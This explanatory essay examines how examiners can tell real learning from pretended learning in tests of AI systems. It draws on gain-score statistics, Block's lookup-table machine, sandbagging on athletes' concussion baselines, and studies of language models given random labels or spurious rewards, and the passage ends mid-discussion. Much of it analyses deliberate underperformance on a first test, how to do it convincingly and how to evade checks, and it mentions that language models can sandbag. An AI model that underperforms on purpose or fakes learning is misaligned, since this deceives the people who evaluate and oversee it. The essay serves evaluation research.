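# Telling real learning from pretended learning in tests of machine intelligence

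## Testing what a system knows and testing how it learns

Researchers usually measure machine intelligence by giving a system questions and counting the right answers. Others measure how well the system learns by testing it, teaching it something and testing it again. But its score can rise even if it learned nothing from the teaching. Suppose a program already knows French, and its designer has set it to answer wrongly until it has seen a French lesson. It fails a French quiz, gets a lesson, then passes the same quiz. An examiner who sees only the two scores will wrongly conclude that the program learned French from the lesson.

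The second score shows that the program knew French when it took the second quiz. Any further claim, such as one about how fast it learns, depends on what it knew before the lesson. The first quiz can't establish that, because a program that fails may not know French or may know it and not show it.

### Static and dynamic tests

Psychologists distinguish static tests, which score what a person can already do, from dynamic tests, which teach during the test and score the response to the teaching. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) applied this distinction to machines. Most standard intelligence tests are static, including the Stanford-Binet and Wechsler scales and Raven's matrices (puzzles in which the test-taker continues a pattern of shapes). Static tests often measure learning ability indirectly, since good learners have usually accumulated a lot of knowledge. However,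 they misjudge someone who learns easily but had little schooling. Legg and Hutter argue that if the capacity to learn defines intelligence, it is a mistake to class that person as unintelligent.

In a dynamic test, the examiner sets a problem, comments on the attempt and sets another, and the test-taker has to use the comments to do better. This takes far more of the examiner's time than marking a paper does, and it gives the examiner's bias more influence. Legg and Hutter thought that a test for machines could avoid both problems by using a machine as the examiner. They also saw that if the examiner worked through a list of test environments in a fixed order, the program might learn the method behind the list. To prevent this, the examiner would have to reset the program's state along the way, which is impossible with a child.

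A study of children provides some evidence on whether an automated teacher works. Büchli, Beckmann and Troche (2026), in *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, randomly assigned 279 Swiss schoolchildren to three versions of a test made of figure puzzles. One group solved the puzzles without feedback. The other two groups got help that became more specific with each repeated error: first a prompt to try again, then a video about the particular mistake, then a video covering all the rules, and finally the answer. One of these groups got the help from a tablet, and the other got it from a trained instructor who sat beside each child. Two weeks later, all the children took the version without feedback. The tablet group scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than the group that had received no feedback, and the instructor group scored 0.84 higher.

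So the automated teacher worked, though less well than the human one. Büchli and colleagues attribute the difference to an adult's constant involvement, which they say kept children persisting and paying attention. I see no reason to expect the same of a program.

Less encouragingly for dynamic testing, scores on the two teaching versions predicted the children's school grades no better than scores on the ordinary version did. Grades partly reflect earlier opportunities, which a dynamic test tries to look past, so Büchli and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation. The result still leaves open how much the extra effort adds. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* reports that psychologists have studied dynamic assessment less in recent years, and attributes the difficulty of such research to the problem of standardising feedback and teaching. That problem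 mostly disappears with computer programs, since an examiner can give each one exactly the same lesson.

### Why skill alone is a poor guide

Legg and Hutter's neglected learner had too little schooling for a static test to be fair. With machines, the worry is usually the opposite, because a developer can give a system an enormous amount of training. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can reach any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good move attached. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough stored situations, it will play any video game well but have almost no ability to cope with anything else.

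Skill at chess is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a computer. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program may have reached the same skill by a method that is useless outside board games. Chollet therefore wants to define intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it started with.

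Chollet's worry is closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Chollet points to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, where the winning models are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest. The law also applies to tests of learning. If developers get credit for the rise between two scores, they can increase it by raising the second score or by deliberately lowering the first.

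In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues complained that evaluators had mostly ignored adaptation and measured performance at a single point in time. They wanted tests of how fast a system learns, how much it retains, whether old knowledge helps with new tasks, and whether new learning damages old skills. They also pointed out that an examiner can offer incentives to do well but can't in general be sure that the test-taker is attempting the intended task, which matters a great deal for the French quiz. For example, a child left alone with a multiple-choice IQ test might fill it in properly, tick boxes to make a pretty pattern, or ignore it.

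### What counts as a lesson

A language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, gets most of its prior knowledge from *pretraining*, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Both stages change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. *In-context learning* does not change the parameters. The model picks up a pattern or a fact from the text it is given, such as a few worked examples in a question, and loses it when that text is gone.

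Fine-tuning and in-context learning can both serve as the lesson in a learning test, but pretraining makes the result hard to interpret. A language model can learn French without anyone intending it, because a large collection of web pages will contain plenty of French, and it may also contain the quiz. Researchers call it *contamination* when a system's earlier training data included test material or something very close to it.

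### The gain score and its weaknesses

The *gain score* is the score after the lesson minus the score before it. Educational researchers use it widely but interpret it cautiously. *Comparing the Weighted Gain Score and a Rasch-Based Approach*, a study of medical education, attributes the gain to the teaching "at least in part", since motivation, prior knowledge and study outside the course also affect results.

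Some of the gain can come from taking the test twice. Vogelaar, Sweijen and Resing (2019), in *Gifted and Average-Ability Children’s Potential for Solving Analogy Items*, tested 74 Dutch children aged seven and eight before and after two short training sessions. Half the children practised analogies with graded help, while the rest did mazes and joined dots. The trained children improved more, but the untrained ones improved too. An examiner can use a control group like this to subtract the gain that didn't come from the lesson. But it would not expose the French program, because a duplicate given a lesson in mazes would keep failing the French quiz, and the French lesson would still seem to have caused the original's improvement.

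Gain scores can also be noisy. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the standard formula for their reliability, meaning the share of the differences between test-takers that reflects something real:

R = (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests and c is the correlation between their scores. If both tests have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores correlate at 0.8, the gain has a reliability of only 0.5. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain's reliability rises to 0.8. Reliable tests can therefore yield unreliable gain scores when test-takers keep roughly the same order from one test to the next.

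Gains also depend on where the learner starts. *Normal gains* describes strong correlations between raw gains and first scores, which make comparisons between learners unfair. A common correction divides the gain by the number of points the learner could still have won, but it only works if the first score is honest. A program that honestly scores 90 out of 100 and then 95 has a raw gain of 5 and a corrected gain of 0.5. If it deliberately scores 10 on the first test and then 95 on the second, its raw gain is 85 and its corrected gain is 0.94.

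### Apparent, real and pretended learning

*Apparent learning* is any rise in a system's score after a lesson, whatever the cause. *Real learning* is a rise caused by information in the lesson that the system lacked. *Elicitation* is prompting or training that makes a system show what it already knew. *Pretended learning* is apparent learning that the system or its designer deliberately produces by holding back prior knowledge until after the lesson.

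Training can draw out an ability a model already had, and this elicitation can look like learning even when no deceit is involved. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) start from what a model can produce in practice with a limited number of attempts. A model that finds the right answer once in a hundred tries will nearly always fail a quiz that allows one try. If training then makes that answer the usual one, the score will jump, although the answer was already within reach. Li and Liu show that a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its starting point, multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Such training can make a rare answer common, but it can't raise a probability of zero. The boundary between eliciting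 an ability and creating one is not sharp, because language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, and what counts as within reach depends on how many attempts the test allows.

A study of medical vocabulary shows how a gain in accuracy can come partly from elicitation and partly from real learning. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model from Meta on 800 medical terms, each paired with its code in a standard catalogue. The model gave the right code for 2.8 percent of the terms before training and 71.9 percent after 20 passes through the material.

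The researchers had also asked the untrained model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers, and counted a fact as latent if the right code turned up at least once. The model acquired latent facts after 2.9 passes on average, against 11.4 for the others. But judging from these averages, under a tenth of the facts were latent, so most of the gain looks like real learning. That conclusion depends on the number of tries, because a code that never turned up in 50 might have turned up in 5,000.

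In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use the course of training to distinguish a latent ability from an absent one, since both can give the same score at the start. Before the model trains on each example, they record, in bits, how improbable the right answer is according to the model's predictions. They add up these figures and subtract the number of bits the trained model would need for the same number of fresh examples. The result estimates how much usable information the model absorbed. It should be small if the ability was latent, because the errors should vanish after a few examples, and larger if the model had to learn the subject.

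This measure is better than a pair of scores, but it is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to answers, so a program that already knew French but revealed it at a beginner's pace would produce the same figures as a real beginner.

A similar problem arises in sports where athletes take a mental test before the season, so that doctors have a baseline to compare with after a blow to the head. Parents interviewed for *Navigating uncertainty* worried that young players score low on purpose, so that a later score after a concussion will look normal. Both tactics spoil the first measurement, but the athlete's hides a decline and the French program's fakes a rise. *The effects of serial assessment using the trail making test* cites an experiment in which only 10.7 percent of college athletes could fake a poor performance without detection. Examiners know a good deal about how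 people fail such tests when they are really trying, but they have no comparable record for a new program, whose designer can choose which wrong answers it gives.

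## How a system can pass a learning test without learning

To pass as a learner, a program that already knows French has to fail the first quiz as a beginner would, recognise the lesson, and then do about as well as a good pupil.

A pretender must take some care to fail convincingly. Suppose the first quiz has 40 questions with two possible answers each. A program that knows no French and guesses will get about 20 right. If the pretender gets every question wrong, the examiner will realise that it knows the answers, because a guesser would score zero only about once in a trillion quizzes. Even a score of 10 or less would happen by luck only about once in a thousand quizzes. The pretender would be more convincing if it guessed at random or made the mistakes that real beginners make.

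The program also needs some sign that the lesson has begun, such as a page of French sentences with English translations. If it mistakes a French sentence in the first quiz for the lesson, it will start answering correctly too soon and the gain will shrink. After the lesson, it still has to hold some knowledge back. A beginner who has spent an hour on food and animals can't use the imperfect subjunctive, so a program that does will look suspicious.

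The gain score reveals none of this, because it counts only the knowledge that the program displays. Let K be the number of questions the program could answer if it tried, and H the number of those that it deliberately gets wrong. The examiner sees K − H. With 1 standing for the first quiz and 2 for the second, the gain is:

gain = (K₂ − K₁) + (H₁ − H₂)

A program's gain in score combines what it learned and what it stopped hiding. Suppose three programs each score 10 on a 100-question quiz before a lesson and 90 after it. The first could answer only 10 questions before the lesson and learned to answer 80 more. The second could answer 90 all along but deliberately missed 80 of them the first time. The third could answer 50, deliberately missed 40 of those, and then learned to answer another 40. An examiner who knows only these two scores can't tell how much a program learned, which could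 be anything from none to 80 questions.

### Two programs with one transcript

The examiner could read the individual answers as well as the totals. Two programs take this short French quiz before and after a lesson, and both give exactly these answers.

| French word | Answer before the lesson | In the lesson? | Answer after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| restaurant | restaurant | yes | restaurant |
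| chien | don't know | yes | dog |
| livre | liver | yes | book |
| pont | don't know | yes | bridge |
| grenouille | don't know | no | don't know |

The first program started with only "restaurant" in its vocabulary and learned three words from the lesson. The second had all five words in its vocabulary from the start. It copied a typical beginner's mistake on "livre", and it withheld its answer for "grenouille" (frog) on both quizzes because the lesson had left that word out.

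No formula applied to this transcript can distinguish the two programs. Both have a raw gain of three words, and any corrected gain, learning speed or pattern of errors the examiner calculates will also be the same for both. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. The examiner should multiply the initial odds that the program is honest by the probability that an honest learner would produce this transcript, divided by the probability that a pretender would. If those probabilities are equal, the odds don't change, so an examiner who began by thinking honesty four times as likely as pretence should still think so afterwards.

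Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that passing a test doesn't show general intelligence, because other methods would also produce the right answers. Inferring the method from the success is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A passing mark doesn't show whether the test-taker understood the subject or had the answer key. Adding a second test doesn't solve this, because a designer who has the answer key can also decide when the program uses it, so the program can appear to improve without learning.

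To pretend to learn, a system needs a good idea of what a learner would know at each stage, or its answers will drift away from a learner's. It also can't fake learning something it doesn't already know, so if the lesson contains anything new to it, it has to learn it or fail. A system that pretends may still be an excellent learner when it needs to be, so exposing the pretence would show only that this particular gain was no evidence of learning.

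### Where the hidden knowledge comes from

In the simplest case, the designer stores the answers in the program beforehand and adds a rule that withholds them until the lesson. The designer has to know roughly what the examiner will teach and ask, but the program can be very crude.

Roitblat describes how built-in answers could work even on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet devised to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to learn the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In Roitblat's scenario, developers generate all the grid patterns that would make sensible puzzles, people label each one with the rules it could illustrate, and the program reports those labels, so the people have done all the reasoning. Roitblat offers this as a possibility, and it would work only if there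 were few enough sensible patterns to label. A grid can have 900 cells in ten colours, which allows 10⁹⁰⁰ different grids, so the restriction to sensible patterns would have to exclude nearly all of them.

In the second case, earlier training supplies the answers and nobody notices. Roitblat points out that a published benchmark (a standard set of test problems with their answers) is likely to end up in the training data of later models. But this contamination alone doesn't produce a gain, because a model that has seen the answers can use them on the first quiz too. Something has to keep the first score down, such as an unfamiliar question format, so that the lesson can then raise the score by eliciting answers the model already had. This case is awkward to investigate because nobody has set out to deceive the examiner, so the developers can truthfully deny any trick and still be wrong about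 what the model learned.

A system that holds back on purpose needs more than stored answers. It has to distinguish a first quiz from ordinary use, something in its goals or training has to favour a low score, and it has to keep holding back until the lesson is over. Researchers have shown that language models can deliberately underperform in tests.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block wrote that a machine might be intelligent and yet not act intelligently, for example because its programming makes it believe that acting intelligently is against its interest. He therefore distinguished a *disposition*, which is roughly what a system will do in response to each input, from a *capacity*, which is what it would do if its internal state were also right. Someone who perfectly feigns stupidity has no disposition to answer sensibly but still has the capacity. The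 first quiz in a learning test measures a disposition, but the examiner needs to know about the system's capacity.

### A machine that stores every conversation

An intelligent system could easily pretend to be stupid. Block set out to show that an unintelligent system could also keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence, even though doing so seems to require intelligence.

Block was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large, well-funded team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

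When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for stored conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It can do this for the whole hour, whatever the judge types. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

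The same machine would pass a learning test, even though its programmers wrote every answer before the test began. In some of its stored conversations, the judge asks for the French word for "bridge", gets the reply "I don't know", explains that it is "pont" and asks again. Because each reply depends on everything typed so far, the machine fails before the lesson and succeeds after it. It would succeed even if the judge invented a word on the spot, since the stored conversations include every word the judge could type.

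Block held that a machine with real mechanisms for learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even if the parents did a lot to produce it. He was answering the obvious objection that his argument would deny intelligence to all machines, since people design them all. His storage machine is different because a programmer thought of each reply, so the team can trace a good pun to the colleague who came up with it.

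Block also answered the complaint that he was changing the meaning of "intelligent". Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. We then learn that he was using each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Most people would stop thinking of him as a genius, although every move was as good as before. Block concluded that the ordinary idea of intelligence already includes how a performance comes about.

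*Real learning* is also defined by its cause. So if Block is right, an examiner who sees only the answers can't be certain that the lesson produced the gain, however long the test is.

### Whether storage would run out

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. If a conversation runs to only 100 words and each word allows just ten sensible continuations, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, compared with around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A machine that can hold an open-ended conversation must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

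In *General intelligence test*, Stuart Armstrong returns to his earlier claim that he wouldn't treat the Turing test as decisive for a system that somebody had optimised to pass it. The usual reply is that the judge can pick any conversation from a huge range, so a narrow list of responses will eventually fail. Armstrong accepts this in theory but wonders whether the range is really that large. People add millions of examples of conversation to the internet every hour, and a reasonably clever program might sort and reuse them well enough to sound human without being able to do much else.

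His doubt is reasonable, because the size argument rules out only the crudest method, which is to store every conversation separately. A developer can instead let many conversations share the same few replies. A fixed test is even easier to fake. To fake learning on a known French quiz of 50 questions, a program needs 50 wrong answers, 50 right ones and a rule for switching between them. Armstrong says that anyone who has the questions to a test in advance can write a program that gets a perfect score.

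The number of possible lessons grows quickly when the examiner chooses part of the lesson at random. For example, 20 invented words can be matched with 20 pictures in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. A developer can't sensibly prepare answers for every possible matching, but can write a general procedure that reads the pairs and remembers them. A program that did this would be using the lesson, and its gain would be real learning, though of a modest kind.

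Armstrong proposes testing a system outside its area of competence, with an examiner who doesn't announce the test beforehand and is free to change the rules. He defines general intelligence as not behaving stupidly in an unfamiliar environment. For example, a system trained to talk might have to solve a practical problem. A developer can prepare less when the examiner has more freedom to choose the test.

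Commenters objected that people fail this standard too. One pointed out that many people can't find a typo in a web page's code. Armstrong conceded that his criteria were unfair to the machine, and said he couldn't think of a method that would reliably catch unintelligent systems without failing some intelligent ones.

Another commenter separated two qualities that the Turing test does not distinguish. *Adaptability* is how quickly a system finds good actions in a new environment, and *knowledge* is the range of environments it has already adapted to. A table of replies carved in stone would have no adaptability but could contain all the knowledge needed to pass. Giving a system specific knowledge requires adaptability from its designer. This argument is very close to Chollet's complaint about tests of skill, and it explains why a learning test looks like an improvement, since such a test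 seems to measure adaptability directly. A system that only pretends to learn can still pass by presenting knowledge it already had as something it has just learned.

### Measures that turn into goals

If developers can prepare for any test they know about, examiners might try using the results differently, as Will Pearson proposed in *Tests make creating AI hard* (2017). Pearson calls a researcher's account of what causes intelligence a *model*, and something the researcher tries to build because of that model a *target*. He uses *measure* for something that shows whether the work is going in the right direction, and *test* for a measure that has also become the target, so that doing well on it is all that counts.

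When a system does better than expected on a measure, the researcher should change the model because its prediction was wrong, but doing better than expected on a test gives nobody a reason to change anything. Pearson blames this for the chatbots that people built for the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test. They could puzzle a judge for a while but couldn't do mathematics or teach children.

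Pearson imagines how the research might have gone differently. Researchers first treat conversation as a fixed list of replies, and find that their program is dull because it says the same things every time. They then build one that learns from past conversations and from how much the judges liked them. It is pleasant to talk to, but it can't learn to add two numbers when a judge tries to teach it. The researchers could respond by adding more data and computing power, but Pearson wants them to conclude that their idea of intelligence left out the ability to learn something new within a conversation.

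Several commenters doubted that this escapes Goodhart's law. One argued that anyone who sets goals for other people gives them a stand-in for what is really wanted, that competent people will exploit it, and that the only protection is to look inside the process and keep revising the goals. Another objected that if the model were perfectly accurate from the start, the researchers would again be working towards a fixed target, with the usual problems. This commenter added that Pearson's procedure pushes them towards that position by constantly improving the model. Pearson replied that someone with a perfect model wouldn't need the measure at all.

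Pearson's distinction, applied to gain scores, helps an examiner who has no stake in the result. A program that gains far more than expected might be a remarkable learner or might have already known the material, so the examiner has reason to find out which. But if a large gain brings developers money or prestige, they will aim for one whatever the examiner calls it.

Schools can face the same temptation. Pearson mentions that the surest way to raise children's test results would be to give them the answers beforehand. A school judged by its pupils' growth over the year has another option, because a poor autumn result makes that growth look larger. Teachers could lower the autumn result without cheating, by not preparing pupils for the test or explaining why it matters.

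### Athletes who fail on purpose

Sports medicine offers better evidence on whether people can deliberately score low on a first test without being caught, because researchers have asked athletes to try. Most of the experiments use ImPACT, a computerised baseline test of memory, attention and reaction speed. A result is invalid if it fails any of the test's five built-in checks, which are listed in *Baseline Neurocognitive Performance and Clearance for Athletes to Return to Contact* (2017). For example, an athlete fails a check by getting fewer than 69 percent of the words right in one memory exercise, or by making more than 30 errors in another exercise.

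According to Colorado College (2012), the psychologist Kristi Erdal asked 75 athletes at the college to do badly on ImPACT, and only eight managed it without being detected. The college summarized the successful cheats as doing "just enough".

Later experiments gave less reassuring results for the built-in checks. *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection, Is More Difficult than It Appears* (Schatz and Glatts, 2013) compared people doing their best with two groups of pretenders, one coached and one not. *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators* (Raab, Peak and Knoderer, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 77 people to take the test normally or to underperform. *Equation makes it harder to 'outsmart' concussion tests* (Schrage, 2017) describes a study by Kathryn Higgins in which 54 high-school athletes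 took ImPACT twice, once trying their best and once subtly failing. *Immediate Post-Concussion and Cognitive Testing (ImPACT)* (Gaudet and Weyandt, 2017) is a review that found four studies that tested the checks on people who were failing deliberately.

| Source | People failing on purpose | Caught by the built-in checks | Result with other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado College | 75 college athletes | 89% | not reported |
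| Schatz and Glatts | one uncoached group, one coached | 60% uncoached, 75% coached | 95% uncoached, 100% coached |
| Schrage, on Higgins | 54 high-school athletes | 65–70% in earlier research | 100% with a new equation |
| Raab and colleagues | 40 people | 50% | 65% had a score in the lowest 1% |
| Gaudet and Weyandt | four studies | about 80% | not reported |

The figures in the last column call for some caution, because Higgins built her equation from the four parts of the test that best separated honest from dishonest attempts in her sample, then tried it on the same sample. She acknowledged that this would make the equation look more accurate than it was. The equation also correctly classified over 90 percent of the honest attempts, so it could have misclassified several percent of the honest athletes as dishonest.

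Many of the pretenders were clumsy. *Can You Outsmart the ImPACT Test?* reports average verbal memory scores of 90.0 for people taking the test normally and 60.9 for those failing on purpose. It also found that the checks caught only half of the pretenders.

In *Can You Outsmart the ImPACT Test?*, the people who escaped detection were more often taking the test for the first time, so experience with it didn't seem to help.

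The effect of coaching probably depends on what the coach explains. Schatz and Glatts found that the checks caught coached pretenders more often than uncoached ones. But *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* summarises earlier research in which people who learned only about the symptoms of brain injury were fairly easy to catch. Those who also learned that some tests are designed to expose faking, and got hints on how to avoid being caught, were quite successful. A program's designer is in a still better position, because the designer can study the examiner's checks and test the program against them as often as necessary.

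Low scores also have innocent causes. *Influence of Special Education, ADHD, Autism, and Learning Disorders on ImPACT Validity Scores in High School Athletes* looked at 33,772 athletes and found that the standard checks rejected 7.1 percent of their first results, and significantly more among those with a neurodevelopmental disorder or a history of special education. When few people cheat, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 50 of 1,000 athletes fail on purpose, checks that catch 80 percent of them but also reject 5 percent of honest results will flag 40 cheats and about 48 honest people.

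Another check uses a task that only a cheat should fail. In *Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion*, people moved a slider until two circles looked the same size. Concussed and healthy people did about equally well, so a very bad result suggests deliberate failure. An examiner could give a program a similarly easy task, but this would catch only a program that fails everything and would miss one that fails only in French.

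ImPACT's own checks would work badly on programs for another reason. They work on people because even an injured person who is trying will seldom score below a certain level. A program that might know no French has no such minimum, since it could score zero without faking.

### When a gain is too large to be chance

Athletes can also show a suspicious gain. Those whose motivation had looked doubtful on a first test improved disproportionately, compared with highly motivated athletes, when they were retested a week after a head injury. *Baseline Neurocognitive Performance* reports this finding from *The impact of motivation on neuropsychological performance in sports-related mild traumatic brain injury* (Bailey, Echemendia and Arnett, 2006). Since a head injury doesn't teach anything, greater effort on the second test is a plausible explanation. The athletes may have been bored during the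 first test rather than failing it on purpose.

Chance also contributes, because people with unusually low first scores have often had some bad luck and on average score closer to the middle next time. The weaker the correlation between the two sets of scores, the larger this effect. For ImPACT's visual memory score, *Baseline Neurocognitive Performance and Clearance for Athletes to Return to Contact* cites a correlation of 0.67 over one week. If the average stays the same, people who score 20 points below it on the first test will on average score about 13 points below it on the second, a gain of nearly 7 points without any learning or extra effort.

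Clinicians deal with this by setting a threshold for *reliable change* and ignoring smaller differences, which could be measurement error. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2 − 2r), where r is the test's reliability over the interval. ImPACT's verbal memory score has a one-week reliability of 0.70, so about 80 percent of chance differences will be smaller than 10 points. Over two years the reliability falls to 0.46, and the 80 percent threshold rises to about 13 points.

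An examiner should use a threshold like this for programs whose scores vary from one attempt to the next, but it protects only against accidental gains. A pretender that deliberately raises its score from 10 to 90 will pass easily. If it does so every time, the examiner will have strong statistical evidence that its score changed, but no evidence that it learned any French.

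## Language models that seemed to learn what they already knew

A language model can improve a lot after a lesson that taught it very little, even when nobody is trying to fool the examiner. Researchers found this by deliberately putting errors in lessons. If a model improves almost as much after a lesson full of wrong answers as after a correct one, the correct answers can't have caused most of the improvement. The model probably had the knowledge already, and something else about the lesson brought it out.

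### Examples with random labels

A simple way to teach a language model a task is to put worked examples in the prompt. To get a model to judge film reviews, for instance, a researcher might show it 16 reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review without a label. Models usually do better with such examples than without them, but this improvement alone doesn't show that they learn from the labels.

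Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by replacing each label with one picked at random from the permitted labels. They used 26 datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment, spotting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. Their six language models ranged from 774 million parameters to the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3, though they tested the two largest on only six datasets. They counted these as 12 models because they used each one in two ways. In the direct method, they compared the model's probability for each label given the text, and in the channel method, its probability for the text given each label.

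Correct examples clearly helped most of the models. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple choice. In another experiment, on nine of the datasets, Min and colleagues made every label wrong. MetaICL, a small model with extra training in the use of examples, kept 92 percent of its improvement on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, kept 97 percent of its improvement on multiple choice but did nearly 10 percent worse on classification.

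Other parts of the examples mattered more. When the researchers replaced the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. When they used random English words as labels, scores for the direct method fell by 5 to 16 points. Examples that didn't pair texts with labels were about as useful as no examples, or worse. So the models did use the prompt to work out what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how the two fitted together. They did this quickly, as scores hardly rose after the first eight examples.

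Min and colleagues say that whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Their models didn't learn new tasks from the prompt if learning a task means picking up the connection between texts and labels, but they did if it includes adapting to the format and the range of answers. The prompt supplied the permitted labels, so some of the gain may be real learning, but about which answers are allowed rather than about film reviews. The ability to tell a good review from a bad one came from pretraining. Min and colleagues conclude that a model's capacity without examples can be greater than its accuracy without examples. This is Block's distinction between capacity and disposition, though no pretence is involved.

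Some results differ from the averages. On a set of financial phrases, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a fairly mild way to corrupt the examples, because in a task with two labels about half of them will be right by chance. A model that did use the labels would get contradictory evidence and might reasonably fall back on what it already knew.

### Recognising a task and learning one

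A stricter test is to flip the labels, so that every good review is labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive". A model that learns from the examples should then reverse its answers, while one that relies on prior knowledge should answer as before. Wei and colleagues (2023) tried this on several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. The small models kept using the labels in their ordinary sense. The large ones could follow the flipped examples, although they presumably had stronger prior associations to overcome.

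The same researchers also tried meaningless labels, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. A model can't have learned in pretraining which of these words goes with good reviews, so it has to learn this from the examples. The ability to do so also appeared mainly in the larger models.

Even success with meaningless labels may involve very little learning. A model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones has to learn only which group is "foo". That is a single bit of information, but it could raise the score from 50 percent to 95. Wei and colleagues have a better example in linear classification, where the model has to work out the dividing line between two groups from labelled points. The examples in this task have to supply much more than the names of two familiar groups, and large enough models could still do it with meaningless labels.

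Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two processes. *Task recognition* is working out from the examples which familiar task this is and applying prior knowledge to it. *Task learning* is picking up a connection between inputs and labels that the model had not met in pretraining. The team tested GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT models on a wide range of classification tasks, and found that models could do fairly well by recognition alone. Recognition didn't improve with larger models or more examples, but task learning improved with both. As a rough guide, a model whose score jumps after a few examples and then stays flat has probably recognised something, while one whose score keeps climbing as examples are added is more likely to be learning.

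In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the two abilities through pretraining and found that they competed. Stronger competition was associated with worse learning from examples. The researchers also combined two small models, which together outperformed a single model more than twice as large.

Later results also count against the claim that labels barely matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse, provided the model could do the task in the first place. Min and colleagues had themselves noted a follow-up in which flipped labels substantially hurt performance.

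These models are several years old, and their scores are a poor guide to current models. If the trend with size has continued, today's models should be better at learning from labels. But Wei and colleagues found that *instruction tuning*, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, strengthened reliance on prior knowledge more than it did learning from the examples. Current chatbots have had a lot of this training, so an examiner can't assume that the effect of size outweighs the effect of instruction tuning, or the reverse.

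### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning on mathematics produced a similar surprise. Usually, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. Only the reward depends on which answers are right. Many researchers had reported large gains from such training, often with Qwen2.5 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024.

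In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with increasingly useless rewards. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It had scored 49.4 percent on these before training.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | the answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 tries | 27.1 points |
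| Incorrect | an answer that the model favoured and that was wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | putting something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers by coin toss therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues got similar results when they randomly rewarded 70 percent, 30 percent or even 0.1 percent of the answers. When they rewarded none, nothing changed, as the mathematics predicts.

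Shao and colleagues point out that a majority of right answers among those rewarded would not explain the result. Their training method, GRPO, scores each answer against the average for its group. If most of the rewarded answers are right, then most of the penalised ones are too, and the two effects should cancel.

Researchers found an imbalance in a part of the method called *clipping*, which limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each piece of text. Let r be the new probability divided by the old one. The limits on r are typically 0.8 and 1.2. Under random rewards, the average update pushes the probability back up if r falls below 0.8 and back down if r rises above 1.2.

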